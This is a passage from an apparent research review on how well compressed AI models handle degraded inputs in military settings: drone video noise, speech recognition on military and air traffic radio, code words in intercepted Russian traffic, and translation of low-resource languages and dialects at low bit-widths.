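They then trained copies of a model that estimates the distance to every point in a picture, using clean images with different kinds of noise added. Training on the recorded noise reduced the distance error, averaged over six indoor flights, by 25%. Gaussian noise of the same strength did not reduce the average error. Gaussian noise filtered to match the recorded noise's balance of coarse and fine patterns reduced it by 10%.

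The result is a reason to doubt that the YOLO12 noise scores predict performance on analogue video, or that training on Gaussian noise prepares a detector for it. However, the test covered only six short flights and measured distance estimation rather than detection. Footage from the war also has its own mix of degradation. The TNO test on three Ukrainian videos showed how much accuracy can vary with video quality, but it used a single classifier and did not separate noise from compression.

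No public test appears to compare detectors of several sizes on video from a real drone link. Amorim and Proença plan to release the noise they recorded. Researchers could add it to labelled drone footage and run all five sizes of YOLO12 on the result. Retraining each size on part of that noisy footage would then show how much of their lost accuracy the small models can recover.

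## Speech recognition on military radio

A poor radio link damages speech as well as video. Armies want software that transcribes radio speech so they can keep a record of their own traffic or search an opponent's. Most of the studies below use Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Very little of that audio is likely to have sounded like a platoon's radio net. The static and clipped phrasing of radio are a covariate shift, while code words cause a concept shift by giving familiar words new meanings.

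### How radio changes speech

Speech contains useful sound up to about 8,000 hertz, but long-range analogue voice radio carries only about 300 to 2,700 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that range, which is one reason operators spell out letters as "sierra" and "foxtrot". High-frequency (HF) radio reaches thousands of kilometres by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. Copies of the signal arrive by several paths and can cancel one another, so the voice fades in and out under the static.

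*RADE* (Rowe and Valin, 2025) measured the effect of the radio channel alone by passing 500 recordings of clearly read English through simulated HF radio and transcribing the results with Whisper. It treats speech with a word error rate (WER) of 30% as barely intelligible and speech with a WER of 5% as effortless to follow. As the signal weakened, analogue voice got worse gradually, while an existing digital system broke down abruptly once its error correction failed. The paper's own system, which encodes the voice with a neural network, reached 5% with a signal 13 decibels weaker than analogue radio needed, or about a twentieth of the power. A better radio can therefore reduce transcription errors, but only for an army's own traffic.

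Digital radios save capacity by sending a compact description of the voice, such as its pitch and the strength of different frequencies, instead of the sound wave. This takes a few thousand bits per second, compared with 128,000 for uncompressed telephone-quality sound, so a short burst of wrong bits can garble a whole syllable. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, tested the effect of such bursts on a low-rate voice codec from P.25, a digital radio standard used by emergency services. Twenty-nine people recruited online and three speech recognisers transcribed licence plates read out in the NATO alphabet by a synthetic voice. At the mildest setting, Whisper Medium and Whisper Large did about as well as the people. With longer bursts of errors, the people did significantly better, and their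 lead grew with burst length. Trained radio operators would probably have outperformed the recognisers by more.

A push-to-talk radio also takes a moment to connect after the speaker presses the button, so someone who talks too soon loses the first syllable. The first word is often a call sign, the name of the unit or aircraft the message is for. Stress makes people talk faster, and Mirzaei, Arzate and Vijay (2025) note in *Enhancing Aviation Communication Transcription* that pilots under stress may abandon the standard phrases.

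Short messages cause another problem for Whisper, which processes sound in 30-second blocks. A three-second order leaves 27 seconds without speech, and Whisper sometimes invents words when nobody is speaking. It can also get stuck repeating a phrase. If it writes "cleared to land" ten times instead of once, the WER is 900%. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) found that in heavy noise, Whisper models inserted more words than the other recognisers it tested. In the worst case, looping produced a word accuracy of −2,061%, or a WER of 2,161%.

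### The Singapore air force's test

The best-documented military case is in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) by Wee, Wong and colleagues, who work for the Republic of Singapore Air Force. They wanted a recogniser that could transcribe Southeast Asian-accented air traffic control speech on limited hardware. Public collections of air traffic speech contain mostly Western accents.

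Wee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Whisper on 37 hours of recordings from an internal archive. Whisper Small has 244 million parameters and needs about 2 gigabytes of memory to run. Whisper Large v3 Turbo has 809 million parameters and needs about 6 gigabytes. Turbo is a pruned version of Large v3 that keeps only 4 of the 32 layers that generate the text. They also tried training on copies of the recordings with some frequencies removed and distortion added to imitate a radio receiver.

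For comparison, they tested models that other developers had tuned on ATCO2, a collection of mostly Western-accented air traffic recordings. They also used ATCOSIM, a set of simulated air traffic exchanges with German, Swiss and French accents. The table gives the WER in per cent:

| Model | Tuned on | Southeast Asian test | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Nothing | 122.6 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
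| Small | Western-accented radio | 70.4 | 42.5 | 54.3 |
| Small | Southeast Asian radio | 9.8 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Turbo | Nothing | 119.7 | 89.9 | 81.7 |
| Turbo | Southeast Asian radio | 11.8 | 51.5 | 41.1 |
| Large v3 | Nothing | 93.4 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| Large v3 | Western-accented radio | 55.3 | 37.6 | 46.3 |

Before tuning, both of the air force's chosen models made more errors than there were words in the Southeast Asian test. Tuning on Western-accented radio cut Small's word error rate to 70.4%, and tuning on local radio cut it to 9.8%. Tuning on Western-accented radio therefore achieved a little under half of the total improvement.

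The rest may not be due to accent, because the local recordings differed in other ways too. There were 37 hours of them, while the Western-tuned Large v3 had trained on only about 2 hours. The training and test recordings also came from the same archive, so they probably shared place names, call signs and perhaps speakers. In the ATCOSIM column, Small did slightly better on European speakers after training on Southeast Asian radio (51.1%) than after training on Western-accented radio (54.3%), which also counts against accent as the main cause. Tuning one copy of Small on 37 hours of Western-accented radio and another on 37 hours of local radio would give a fairer comparison.

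Wee and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to radio noise. Noise surely contributes, but something else must explain most of the untuned models' errors on ATCOSIM, because its recordings are clean. Those models had error rates of 80% to 91% on ATCOSIM, while another Whisper model the researchers cite reached 1.19% after tuning on ATCOSIM and ATCO2.

Part of the improvement from tuning may be due to formatting. If the reference transcript has "three two one" and the model writes "321", the usual scoring counts one substitution and two deletions, a WER of 100% for a number the model recognized correctly. Tuning teaches a model to write numbers the way the reference transcripts do, so some of the improvement may have no value to a listener. Rescoring every model with the numbers in one format would show how much of the improvement comes from formatting.

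### Small and large models on familiar and unfamiliar accents

After local tuning, Small and Turbo did about equally well on local speech. On the test recordings, Small had a WER of 9.8% and Turbo 11.8%. On the validation recordings, which the researchers used to pick the best version of each model, Small had a WER of 12.2% and Turbo 11.8%. The best version of Small had also trained with the imitation radio effects and the best version of Turbo had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

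The larger models did better on accents they had not been tuned for. The locally tuned Turbo led the locally tuned Small by 5.9 points on ATCO2 and 10.0 on ATCOSIM. The Western-tuned Large v3 led the Western-tuned Small by 15.1 points on Southeast Asian speech, but by only 4.9 on ATCO2, the collection used to tune them both.

Pruning may also reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar speech. The pruned Turbo model is about as accurate as the full Large v3 on ordinary benchmarks, according to Wee and colleagues, but without tuning its WER was 26 points higher on Southeast Asian radio.

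The 2-gigabyte model therefore looks good enough for an air force that transcribes its own controllers. A unit that intercepts transmissions from strangers has more reason to carry the larger model. The 9.8% figure is probably optimistic for ground combat, because controllers work away from gunfire and mostly use standard phrases.

### Why cleaning the audio can add errors

Removing noise before transcription can make the transcript worse. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, with four recognisers and ten conditions ranging from no added noise to heavy noise. De-noising raised WER in all 40 combinations, by 1.1 to 46.6 points. The paper's version of WER ignores formatting differences such as "5mg" versus "five mg", so these do not explain the increase.

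Cleaning recordings with loud hospital noise raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. Random hiss, the closest of the three kinds of noise to radio static, gave the worst results. When the hiss was loudest, cleaning added 34.9 points to Whisper's error rate. Even on recordings without added noise, cleaning added 1.3 to 3.2 points across the four recognisers.

The cleaning software splits the sound into short slices and each slice into frequencies, then turns down the frequencies it classifies as noise. Its developers trained it to make speech sound better to people, not to keep every cue that a recogniser uses. Consonants such as "s", "f" and "t" are short bursts of hiss, so the software may weaken them along with the static. Whisper was trained on many noisy recordings, so cleaning can also replace noise like that in its training data with distortions that were absent from it.

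In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026) also found that Whisper made more errors when they cleaned the audio. On recordings that included some from police body-worn cameras, its WER was 29.8% when they only evened out the volume, and between 37.0% and 45.0% with three kinds of cleaning.

Cleaning the audio has worked in other settings. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites a method that cut WER by a relative 30% or more on a standard test of noisy speech. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), cleaning helped an untuned Whisper recognise the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes them hard to understand, but it generally brought no further gain once the researchers had tuned Whisper on such speech. Cleaning may therefore be worth trying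 on an unfamiliar kind of radio when there are no labelled recordings to train on.

The Singapore team also cleaned its recordings, using a method that turns down any frequency whose level falls below a threshold. Its good result doesn't contradict the other studies, because the tuned models were trained on cleaned audio and could adapt to it. But the team seems to have cleaned the recordings before setting some aside for the test. If so, the untuned models also transcribed cleaned audio, which may have inflated their error rates of 122.6% and 119.7%. Anyone who fields such a system can quickly check the effect of cleaning by transcribing the same hundred messages with and without it.

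### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

Published error rates for similar speech range from almost zero to about a third. Ulinski, Medjuck and colleagues (2024) built software to grade trainee radio operators and reported the lowest rate in *Automated Radio Operator Utterance Recognition for US Navy Training*. Mirzaei and colleagues tuned distil-Whisper, a version of Whisper with about half the parameters, on US air traffic radio.

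| Study | Speech | Tuned or adapted? | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulinski and colleagues | Fixed Navy phrases | Yes | 0.16% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | US air traffic radio | Yes | 3.86% |
| Wee and colleagues | Southeast Asian air traffic radio | Yes | 9.82% |
| Vishnoi and colleagues | Body-worn cameras and other recordings | No | 32.44% |

The Navy software was given the phrase that the trainee was supposed to say, which made its task much easier. The recordings were also fairly clean, and the researchers left out any that were slurred or too fast. Even so, the software at first accepted only 51% of the correctly spoken fixed phrases, largely because it tended to write "i" for "aye". Allowing that spelling raised the figure to 90%, and allowing others, such as "loo boil" for "lube oil", raised it to 97%. The extra spellings also raised the number of wrong phrases that the software accepted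 from 9 to 41 out of 1,646. This approach suits a navy that writes its own phrase book, but it needs a list of expected phrases, which nobody has for an opponent's radio traffic.

Mirzaei and colleagues used about 70 hours of recordings from three American airports. They dropped every transmission the transcribers had marked unintelligible, which removes some of the cases where a listener most needs help. The training and test recordings came from the same three airports and probably shared many controllers. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. With the best of their first training settings, WER was between 3.2% and 5.1% on four of the parts and 11.3% on the fifth, so the error rate could more than triple without any change of airport, country or radio system. Training settings mattered even more, and poor ones left WER as high as 52.7%.

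The body-camera figure comes from an untuned model transcribing open conversation, with sirens, wind and people talking over one another. The test was also small. Its eight recordings last 31 minutes, but the score covers only 484 words, about three minutes of continuous speech. Only four recordings came from body-worn cameras, and the others included a parliamentary debate and a television interview.

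Distil-Whisper's 3.86% is therefore no evidence that it would beat the Singapore models on the same radio. To rank them, someone would have to run them all on the same recordings, with one rule for writing numbers and no unintelligible messages removed.

### One wrong word in an order

Suppose an officer says "do not fire on the vehicles at the northern crossing". One recogniser drops the word "not", which turns the order into an instruction to fire but counts as only one error in ten words, a word error rate (WER) of 10%. Another drops "the" twice and has a WER of 20%, although its transcript keeps the meaning of the order.

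The Singapore air force achieved a word error rate (WER) of 9.82%. If each word independently had that chance of being wrong, a ten-word order would have a 36% chance (0.9018^10) of being transcribed perfectly. In practice, errors cluster in the worst transmissions, so probably more than 36% of such orders would be transcribed perfectly, while others would be useless.

Wee and colleagues also note that a single error has a large effect on a short clip's WER, and they suggest measuring errors of meaning. For orders, a tester could count a transcript as correct only if the action, target, place, time and any "not" are all right. The Navy's requirement of a correct verdict on 97% of whole messages was closer to this than WER is.

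### Code words in Ukraine

An accurate transcript can still be useless if the listener doesn't know the code. The Star's *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024), an Associated Press report from the front, describes a Ukrainian radio operator who overheard the Russian order "Brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange." It meant to prepare five Chinese-made artillery shells and fire them at a particular Ukrainian position. The operator warned the commander there, who had a few minutes to get his men into trenches. In the same code, "cucumbers" were mortars and "carrots" were grenade launchers.

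The operator's unit needed months to work this out. Its members compared what they heard with drone images and maps, and checked where shells landed after the Russians named a target. They also had to allow for false messages, which the Russians sent because they knew someone was listening.

Speech recognition software might replace an odd phrase in this order with a more ordinary one, because recognisers favour sequences of words that were common in their training data. It might also transcribe every word correctly but still fail to convey the order, because the transcript would seem to be about tea.

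More training on general speech would not solve the second problem, and the Russians could swap the meanings of "carrots" and "cucumbers" overnight. If an army kept the code in a separate glossary, analysts could change two lines instead of retraining a model. They would still have to discover the swap, and the best evidence for it would come from drone images and impact craters rather than the radio.

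Slang is easier because it changes slowly and often resembles the standard word. In *A New Era of Warfare* (2022), Primer, an American company that sells AI to the military, described how it processed unencrypted Russian radio early in the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its software cleaned the audio, transcribed it, translated it into English and picked out orders, places and weapons. The weapons model, which Primer had trained the year before, did not recognise "Helis" as helicopters. The location model missed the map coordinates that artillery units use, and the summariser performed poorly when speakers kept repeating their own names.

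More training on labelled examples can fix failures like these. Primer's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* quotes a WIRED report that the company's engineers had retrained some models to recognise colloquial terms for vehicles and weapons. Primer published no error rates from before or after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The first step in Primer's process, noise removal, also looks riskier now than it did in 2022.

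### Tests of language models on military jargon

The language models that would interpret these transcripts have improved considerably since 2022. A NATO research activity described in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) stressed that such models need accurate knowledge of military language and jargon. Developers have since tested whether small models can learn it.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) introduces 973 multiple-choice questions on US military doctrine and defence news. Six general models of about 8 billion parameters scored between 63% and 78%, where guessing would give 25%. A model of the same size that the researchers had trained on military documents scored 86%. An untuned model of 30 billion parameters scored 78%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's large model from 2025, scored 92%. GPT-5 had also helped to choose the questions, which may have raised its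 score.

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *EdgeRunner 20B* for a model their company sells for offline use. They tuned an open 20-billion-parameter model on 1.6 million military questions and answers, then stored most of its weights in 4-bit form. In twelve comparisons with GPT-5 on military questions, the model won three, lost two and tied seven.

A tie here means only that the test could not separate the two models. On the 142-question cyber operations test, the small model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting, and this still counted as a tie. The result on the largest test, which has 5,000 questions, is more convincing: the small model made 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting. But the company keeps its questions secret and publishes only relative error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often either model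 was wrong.

Both projects suggest that an edge model can learn official military vocabulary well. But the tests used written English and terms that mostly have published definitions. The transcript of a radio intercept may contain incomplete sentences, transcription errors and words that soldiers invented recently.

The closest evidence on invented codes comes from Chinese online reviews, whose writers sometimes disguise their meaning. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested four models on detecting coded language and naming its type. One type was the ambiguous homophone, a word that sounds like the one the writer means. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, GPT-5-mini scored 0.63 on this type and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.59, while two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.30 and 0.26. The smaller models were also from older families, so size may not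 explain the whole gap.

Military code words could be harder still, since a code word like "carrot" doesn't sound like its meaning, "grenade launcher", in Russian or English. But an army can give the model a glossary, which the reviews test did not provide. No public test appears to measure how well small models use a glossary on intercepted radio. Researchers could give a model real transcripts with a glossary, swap some of the entries and see whether its interpretations change to match. They should also include transcripts with recognition errors, because a glossary entry for "carrots" doesn't help if the recogniser has written "carats".

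## Translation of low-resource languages and dialects by compressed models

Soldiers at a checkpoint, medics treating a villager and analysts reading captured phones may need to understand a language that nobody in their unit speaks. Often it is a low-resource language, meaning one with little text or recorded speech available for training. Translation services in data centres cover many such languages, but a unit near the front may have no link to them, and using a link can reveal its position. The alternative is an edge model, which runs on the unit's own device. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so developers usually quantize a model of that size before putting it on a phone or tablet.

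### How a dialect differs from a low-resource language

Pashto is a low-resource language. It has 60 to 80 million speakers, mostly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but Whisper's training audio contains almost none of it, according to *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (Rahman, 2026). The main remedy is to train on more Pashto data.

A model can translate a dialect poorly even when the language has plenty of training data. Most formal Arabic text is in Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used in news and official documents, while people speak Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Moroccan and other dialects. A model may therefore misunderstand a farmer in Morocco even when its developer truthfully lists Arabic as a supported language.

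Pronunciation varies between dialects. One Pashto consonant is close to "sh" in Kandahar and to "kh" in Peshawar, so people call the language Pashto in one city and Pakhto in the other. Spelling varies too, because people who type a mainly spoken dialect write words as they hear them. Even in standard Pashto, different keyboards use different codes for the same letter, as Rahman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*. A program can then treat two words that look identical as different.

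Varieties of Arabic can share little vocabulary. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), human translators put 3,135 exam questions into five dialects. One answer, "only for women", is roughly *faqat lada al-nisa* in standard Arabic, *bass and el-settat* in Egyptian and *ghir and l-ayalat* in Moroccan. Of all the distinct words in the Saudi and standard versions, 70% appeared in both, compared with 41% for Moroccan and standard. Exam questions contain many technical terms that dialects borrow from the standard language, so everyday speech probably overlaps less. In the training data for *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (Alabdullah, Han and Lin, 2025), standard Arabic shared only 19% of its vocabulary with Levantine and 28% with Egyptian.

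Unfamiliar sounds and spellings are covariate shifts. Some words also change meaning between dialects, which is a concept shift. *Mashi* means "okay" in Egypt and "not" in Morocco, so a model has to identify the speaker's dialect before it can translate the word.

### Five models at 4 and 2 bits

Marie and Fujita (2025) measured how quantization affects translation between English and 55 languages. They tested five general-purpose language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and four quantization methods. They give detailed scores for Japanese, French, Polish, Bengali, Malayalam (a language of southern India) and Zulu.

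The main metric is COMET, a neural network that scores a machine translation using the original sentence and a human translation. It was trained to predict the ratings people give to translations, so it can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the human translation.

COMET is useful for ranking two systems on the same language pair, but a score of 75 may represent a different level of quality in Bengali than in French. It can also give high scores to empty output or untranslated text. According to *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), translation scores in general are least reliable for systems of similar quality, as a model and its 4-bit copy often are. Alabdullah and colleagues rejected COMET for Arabic dialects after it did poorly in early trials.

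At 4 bits, the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters rarely lost more than one COMET point. The smallest model lost up to 5.4 points, when it translated into Bengali. The same model lost only 1.6 points on Bengali when it was quantized with GGUF instead, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF gave the most consistent results overall, perhaps partly because its 4-bit format stores some weights more precisely.

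The largest 4-bit loss occurred in a mid-sized model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on Bengali-to-English translation fell from 72.2 to 61.0 when compressed with a method called AutoRound. Qwen3-8B, which has about as many parameters, fell only from 83.6 to 82.9. Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Llama 3.1 does not, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much translation quality a model will lose to compression in a given language.

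COMET may also understate the damage. In a separate test with GGUF, Llama-3.1-8B's COMET score for translation from Bengali fell 7%, from 72.4 to 67.5. Its chrF score, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell 43%, from 32.6 to 18.7. The gap is possibly because the 4-bit model sometimes left the text in Bengali, which COMET can score too highly.

Strangely, the 2-bit copy scored 34.3 on chrF, slightly higher than the original. Removing more bits can't restore knowledge of Bengali, so the 4-bit copy probably scored lower because it had lost something else, such as its tendency to follow the instruction to translate. A developer should therefore test the exact file that will go on the device, in the language soldiers will need.

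Going down to 2 bits did much more harm. The table shows how many COMET points each model lost when translating from English, using GGUF:

| Model | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.0 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 12.2 | gained 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 29.4 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
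| Qwen3-32B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points when translating into Japanese and French, but 16 to 17 points when translating into Bengali and Malayalam. A developer who tested only Japanese and French might approve it and miss the larger loss.

Marie and Fujita conclude that the lower a language's score is before quantization, the more it drops. Most of the table fits this, but Zulu is an exception in the smaller models, which translated it so poorly to begin with that its score had little room to fall. Qwen3-1.7B scored 27.3 in Zulu before quantization and 31.2 after it, and its translations were probably unusable in both cases. In the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, which started with better Zulu scores, Zulu dropped the most of all six languages. Because COMET points aren't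 comparable across languages, the safest comparisons are between models in the same language. In Bengali, for example, the loss shrinks from 19.3 to 16.2 to 5.3 points as the Qwen3 models grow.

Translation into English suffered less from compression. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B lost 2.3 points from Bengali into English and 16.2 from English into Bengali. A soldier's device might therefore give the gist of a letter but write a garbled reply. The test of translation into English was probably too easy, though, because its Bengali texts had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing.

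For most of these languages, compressing a 32-billion-parameter model to 2 bits would waste memory that a tablet may not have. Translating into Bengali, Qwen3-8B at 4 bits scored 75.2 with roughly half the memory of Qwen3-32B at 2 bits, which scored 74.7. The two were also nearly equal in Malayalam, at 56.4 and 56.1, and the larger model had a clear lead only in Zulu.

### Calibrating in the target language

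Some methods of quantizing language models use sample text, usually English, to find which weights need the most precision. Marie and Fujita quantized Llama-3.1-8B with an English sample and, separately, with a Bengali one. The unquantized model scored 75.6 for translation into Bengali, and both 4-bit versions scored 75.1. At 2 bits, using the Bengali sample instead of the English one raised the score from 44.9 to 48.0, recovering 3.1 of the 30.7 points lost to quantization. French scores hardly changed.

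The paper's text and table disagree about the results for translation from Bengali into English. At 2 bits, the text reports a 0.8-point gain from the Bengali sample, but the table shows a higher score for the English sample. At 4 bits, the table shows a 1.9-point gain from the Bengali sample, but the text describes the difference as negligible. All the scores come from single runs, so gaps of this size may be due to chance.

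Calibration in the target language is still worth trying at 2 bits, since it needs only a small sample of ordinary text (10,000 tokens, or word pieces, in this test) and no translations. A developer can gain a little more by having the model always choose the most likely next word instead of picking among likely words at random. This raised the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B's scores by up to 1.5 points when translating from Bengali.

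### Studies that found little loss

Other studies of compressed multilingual models report much smaller losses. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (Alshehhi, Sharshar and Guizani, 2025) compared eleven models on multiple-choice questions in English, Arabic and Kannada, a language of southern India. It reports that storing the weights in 8 bits changed Kannada accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

But ten of the eleven models scored between 22% and 27% in Kannada before compression, and guessing among four answers gives 25%, so quantization could not lower their scores much. The eleventh, BLOOMZ-7.1B, is a better test. It scored 34.6% at full precision, 34.5% at 8 bits and 34.0% at 4 bits. This is evidence of robustness, though choosing one of four answers is easier than writing a sentence in Kannada.

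Alshehhi and colleagues also argue that pruning hurts Kannada more than other languages, but in their results Arabic had a larger relative drop. After removing 40% of BLOOMZ-7.1B's weights, they report drops of 7.9% for Kannada, 4.8% for Arabic and 3.1% for English. The Kannada figure is relative, while the other two are in percentage points. The relative drops are 7.9% for Kannada, 11.6% for Arabic and 6.9% for English.

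Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, made models up to 92% smaller, typically losing 2% to 10% in performance. They started with models that cover about 100 languages and made separate versions for Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. They used distillation to halve the number of layers, pruned the remaining layers, and kept only the 40,000 most common word pieces in the target language.

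Much of the saving came from dropping other languages. In one version, trimming the word list alone raised the reduction from 40% to 85% without lowering the average score. An army that needs only Swahili can therefore save a lot of memory, but it would need another model for a country where people speak another language.

The average also obscures a serious failure in Maltese, which had the least training data of the three languages. At the smallest size, the score for finding names of people, places and organisations fell from 69.2 to 37.1 in Maltese, compared with a fall from 91.0 to 88.2 in Slovak. Names are often what an intelligence analyst most wants from a text. These models only label text, so the study doesn't show how well a translation model would perform after the same compression.

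The most direct counter-evidence comes from a 2026 competition to compress Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, for translation. In *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) report that a simple 4-bit version reduced the model from 22.7 to 7.8 gigabytes, while its score for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic fell only from 61.5 to 60.7. Several entries shrank the model further, to between 6 and 7 gigabytes, with little loss in score. Heavy pruning lowered scores much more. One entry that removed half of the model's feed-forward channels, the units that do much of the processing within each layer, scored 48.9.

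This result agrees with Marie and Fujita more than it seems to, because they also found small losses at 4 bits in larger models, and Egyptian is probably the Arabic dialect with the most text online. The competition did not test a rare dialect or a 2-bit version of the model.

Its scores should also be read with some caution, because the organisers used a metric related to COMET that works without a human translation. On that metric, a model with a quarter of its feed-forward channels removed scored 70.7 in Egyptian Arabic, 9 points above the uncompressed original. On a second metric, which counts errors, it did slightly worse than the original. One possible explanation is that the pruned model wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian and the first metric gave standard Arabic a higher score. A native speaker could check this in a few minutes.

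### Spoken Arabic varieties

Altakrori and colleagues gave their exam questions to 19 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy was lower in all five dialects than in standard Arabic. The questions are the same in every version, so the drop isn't due to harder subject matter, although small translation errors may have contributed.

Alabdullah and colleagues tested translation from Levantine, Gulf and Egyptian Arabic into standard Arabic. This could be a useful first step for a device, since many tools already handle standard Arabic. They fine-tuned models on up to 62,775 sentence pairs from travel phrases and social media. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

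| Model | Fine-tuned? | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 46.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | No | 31.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | Yes | 49.9 |
| Gemma2-27B | Yes | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | No | 44.6 |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma2-9B's score by 18.5 points, enough to beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's large model from 2024. The comparison favors the fine-tuned models because their training and test sentences came from the same two collections. A fine-tuned model can learn the wording those translators preferred, while GPT-4o loses points for correct translations that are worded differently. Size still made a difference among the smallest models, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 3-billion one by 9 points, but the 27-billion Gemma did no better than the 9-billion one.

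Alabdullah and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model at 16 and 4 bits. The 4-bit version scored 37.4 instead of 37.7, a loss of 0.9%, and needed 4.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 12.1. Marie and Fujita's smallest model lost more than that in several languages. One difference is that Marie and Fujita quantized finished models, whereas Alabdullah's team trained theirs in 4-bit form, so the training could partly make up for the rounding. Another is that the 3-billion-parameter model translated into standard Arabic, which it had probably seen far more of than Zulu or Malayalam.

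Pooling dialects seems to help an army with little data. A model trained on all three dialects scored 42.7 on Egyptian, compared with 38.6 for one trained only on the Egyptian sentences. The pooled model had about three and a half times as many training sentences, so the gain may come from quantity as much as from what the dialects share. Adding 48,000 training pairs, mostly standard Arabic sentences that GPT-4o had reworded, lowered Gemma2-9B's score from 49.9 to 46.9.

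Specifying the input dialect to the model requires no extra training. It raised the untuned Llama-3.3-70B's score from 30.9 to 34.3 and GPT-4o's from 39.1 to 40.5. A patrol in Syria could set its device to "Levantine" before leaving base.

Most of the untuned models did best on Egyptian Arabic. Alabdullah and colleagues attribute this to the amount of Egyptian Arabic online, since other research has found Levantine grammar closer to that of standard Arabic. But in their own data, Egyptian shares the most vocabulary with standard Arabic, which could also explain the result. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a dialect such as Sudanese, which has little text online regardless of how much vocabulary it shares with standard Arabic.

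### Mixed Ukrainian and Russian

Many Ukrainians speak *surzhyk*, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. A sentence may be Ukrainian except for a few Russian words, often nouns. Similar words with different meanings can also cause translation errors. *Nedilia* means "Sunday" in Ukrainian, while *nedelya* means "week" in Russian. If a surzhyk speaker says that a unit will stay until *nedilia*, a model needs context to translate the word correctly.

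No public study appears to measure how well compressed models translate surzhyk. The nearest evidence comes from questions about food. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) searched a large collection of web text for dishes with different names in Ukrainian and Russian. In the Ukrainian text, 41% of the mentions used the Russian name. Qwen and Llama models were worse at answering Ukrainian questions about dishes whose names were not standardised in such text. This suggests that mixing the two languages in training data can harm a model even when the user writes proper Ukrainian. Such dishes may also be more obscure, so mixing is not the only possible cause.

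In speech, an overall word error rate can hide mistakes at the points where speakers switch languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 recordings that mix English with Yoruba, a Nigerian language. The best speech recogniser and a leading audio language model (a language model that accepts sound) had statistically indistinguishable word error rates, but the audio model was significantly better on every measure that focused on the switches. If surzhyk behaves similarly, a recogniser could have an adequate overall word error rate and still miss the Russian noun that names a weapon. Some of the audio models in the study, however, translated the speech or added comments when they should have transcribed it.

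### Pashto in clear recordings

Many speech translation systems first turn speech into text. This step can fail badly for Pashto, even without the radio noise and unfamiliar accents of air traffic recordings. Rahman's benchmark used sentences read aloud in fairly good conditions. Whisper models of every size produced recognisable Pashto script in at most 0.8% of the clips, even when the language was set to Pashto. Most sizes wrote the words in Arabic, Dari or Urdu script, which lacks several Pashto letters.

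Larger models were not reliably more accurate. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, Whisper Small had a word error rate (WER) of 120%, while the larger Whisper Medium had one of 461%, apparently because its output became repetitive. OmniASR, which has only 300 million parameters but was trained on some Pashto, reached 45%. The best untuned model, SeamlessM4T, reached 40% with 2.3 billion parameters but ran about fifteen times slower than OmniASR.

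In the separate fine-tuning study, Rahman trained three sizes of Whisper on 113 hours of Common Voice recordings. These are their word error rates:

| Whisper model | Parameters | Untuned | Tuned on Pashto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74 million | 171.4% | 27.1% |
| Small | 244 million | 120.4% | 24.9% |
| Large v3 Turbo | 809 million | 110.2% | 23.4% |

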